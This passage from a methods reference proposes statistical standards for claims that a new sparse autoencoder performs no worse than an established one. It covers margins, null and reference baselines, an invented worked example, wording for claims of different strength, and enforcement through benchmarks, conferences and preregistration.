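Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three frozen SAEs on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, then comparing all four on every metric the paper relies on. This can show that the new SAE has learned something. It can't show that the new SAE is no worse than an established one, because the comparison doesn't include an established SAE.

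Barez and colleagues propose the broadest protocol, which covers the accuracy of attributions, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. The researcher defines the scope, chooses baselines, varies seeds and settings, measures all five dimensions and reports the failures. For probes, they also recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs. If a probe scores 0.90 on the real labels and 0.70 on random ones, only the difference of 0.20 is evidence about the property being probed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that measuring all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies.

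### A reporting template

The template below is this reference's own synthesis of CONSORT and the five computing sources. Nobody has tested it yet. The example is invented.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | SAEs trained on 50 million tokens are no worse than SAEs trained on 500 million, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B |
| Reference method | A standard BatchTopK SAE, retrained for this comparison, with 20 tuning runs for each method |
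| Null method | Frozen encoder for probing, frozen decoder for RAVEL |
| Metrics and order of tests | Five-feature probing on 113 datasets, then RAVEL, stopping at the first failure |
| Margins, with reasons and date | Probing: 0.010, or ten more errors per 1,000 texts. RAVEL: 0.030, a quarter of the M1 of 0.12 from a pilot, with no evidence yet about users' needs. Recorded on 3 March, before any final run |
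| Number of runs | Ten training seeds per method, for about a 90% chance of passing on RAVEL if the methods are equal |
| Interval | Two-sided 95% t-interval, using one score per training run |
| Variants and lost runs | Six variants tried on separate seeds, no failed runs |
| Advantage | 10.8 GPU-hours saved per SAE (95% interval 10.6 to 11.0) |
| Link to earlier comparisons | The reference is the original method, not one that earlier passed as "no worse" |

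The paper would then give the results for all three methods:

| | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (C) | 0.810 | 0.720 |
| New method (T) | 0.807 | 0.702 |
| Null method (N) | 0.760 | 0.560 |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Interval for C − N | 0.046 to 0.054 | 0.141 to 0.179 |
| Interval for T − N | 0.043 to 0.051 | 0.123 to 0.161 |
| Interval for C − T | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.001 to 0.037 |
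| Margin | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Result | Non-inferior | Not shown |

Both metrics can detect that the null method is worse, so the comparison is meaningful. The new SAE passes on probing because its largest plausible loss, 0.007, is within the margin. It fails on RAVEL, where the largest plausible loss is 0.037, above the margin. The researchers planned to test probing first, so they can keep that claim despite the RAVEL result.

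The abstract could say: "On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on a tenth of the data were at most 0.01 worse than standard SAEs on sparse probing. We did not show that the loss on RAVEL was below 0.030, and it could be as large as 0.037." A reader who can accept a loss of 0.04 on RAVEL can still use the result. If the true loss equals the observed 0.018, the researchers would need about 59 seeds per method for a 90% chance of showing that it is below 0.030.

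### Choosing the words

The wording should become stronger only as the evidence does. This scale, also a synthesis, runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The scores were 0.807 and 0.810" | One run of each method |
| "No difference detected" | A 95% interval that contains zero, printed next to the phrase |
| "The loss on benchmark B is at most L" | The upper end of the 95% interval, plus a null method that falls short of the reference by more than L |
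| "No worse than X by more than M on benchmark B" | A justified margin fixed in advance, an interval for the loss that ends below M, a reference that beats the null method by at least M, and a new method that also beats the null method |
| "No worse than X on any of these benchmarks", with the margins | The same evidence on every benchmark |
| "Equivalent to X within M on benchmark B" | A margin justified for equivalence and fixed in advance, a 90% interval wholly between −M and M, and the same checks against the null method |

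The RAVEL result in the example barely qualifies as "no difference detected". If the new SAE had scored 0.002 lower, the interval would have excluded zero and the accurate description would have been "worse". The phrase can therefore mislead unless the interval appears beside it. Brom and Weigang never treat such a result as evidence of equivalence.

"On par", "matches" and "comparable" don't specify how strong a claim is. Authors can use them as shorthand after stating the margin and the benchmark, but the abstract should contain the full claim because later papers often repeat only what the abstract says. None of this evidence supports calling the methods "equivalent" without specifying a margin and a benchmark.

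### Who could enforce it

Benchmark maintainers are in the best position to prevent drift. They could give every leaderboard two permanent entries, a null method and the original reference method. Each new method's page would then show how far its score is from both. Maintainers could rerun the two entries whenever they changed the software or the judge model. If the original reference's score moved by more than the usual noise, users would know the benchmark had changed.

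The permanent entries would be most useful if maintainers published the SAEs themselves, trained from several seeds, so that researchers could evaluate them with their own code. Maintainers would have to train new SAEs for each language model, and they still couldn't see how many variants a researcher had tried before submitting the best.

Conferences can set reporting requirements for papers that don't use a leaderboard. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, already requires authors to complete a checklist, which Korznikov and colleagues reprint. The item on statistical significance covers error bars, their sources of variation and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors, but not margins. NeurIPS could add a question: "If the paper claims that a method performs as well as another, what was the margin, when did you fix it and what is the interval for the difference?"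 To limit drift, a second question could cover whether the reference method had replaced an earlier one based on a similar claim.

Authors can preregister the comparison without waiting for anyone else, by publishing a dated plan before they score the new method. The plan would contain the template's items down to the interval, and would name the original method as a reference to guard against drift. Preregistration can restrain a paper's conclusions. For example, Brom and Weigang preregistered a criterion for a system that retrains itself as its data change, and their abstract reports that the system missed it.

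Preregistration is easier to abuse with benchmarks than with drug trials. A researcher can run a 30-minute evaluation, look at the score and then publish a plan as if it had been written beforehand, whereas a company can't secretly run a large trial before registering it. One remedy is for the benchmark's maintainers to draw the evaluation seeds or release the test items only after the researcher has registered the plan and submitted the trained SAE. This also stops the researcher from choosing between variants after seeing the final scores.

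A shared record of claims would make chains of comparisons easier to follow. Barez and colleagues cite a proposal for a platform that tracks and audits interpretability claims across papers. If each entry included the reference method and the margin, anyone could trace a method back to the original and count the permitted losses in between. Software could do some of the checking, such as searching a draft for "on par" and flagging any use without a margin. Krishnamachari released a similar tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that audits a draft paper against the tutorial's principles.

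### Objections

One objection to these rules is that they would slow down interpretability, which is a young and exploratory field. Following them can take a lot of compute. If each reference or frozen SAE takes about 12 GPU-hours to train, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the final runs in the invented example need about 370 GPU-hours. A small group might reasonably prefer to use that compute for a new idea.

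The template applies only to papers that claim a new method is no worse. A researcher who is exploring can report the scores as exploratory and make no such claim. A group with little compute can also limit its claim to two particular SAEs, which requires extra evaluation runs but no extra training. In the example, published copies of the reference and frozen SAEs would cut the training for the final runs to about 12 GPU-hours. The groups with the least compute would benefit most from such copies, and they are also the most likely to rely on a paper's claim that a method needing less compute is "on par".

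The other objection is that checklists invite box-ticking. Schiller and colleagues' survey supports this, since most authors gave a margin without a reason. The NeurIPS checklist has the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues answered "Yes" to its question about error bars because their appendix gives standard deviations "for all metrics". But a figure caption in the same paper discloses that the automated interpretation scores come from a single run, so the "Yes" is less accurate than the caption.

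A question is harder to answer carelessly if it requires a number rather than a "Yes". If a paper gives a margin of 0.030 and an interval whose upper end is 0.037, any reader can see that the claim fails, even if the authors claim success in the abstract. A template can't prevent authors from choosing a convenient margin or a weak reference method, but it can make the choice visible, so that a reviewer can object to a specific number.
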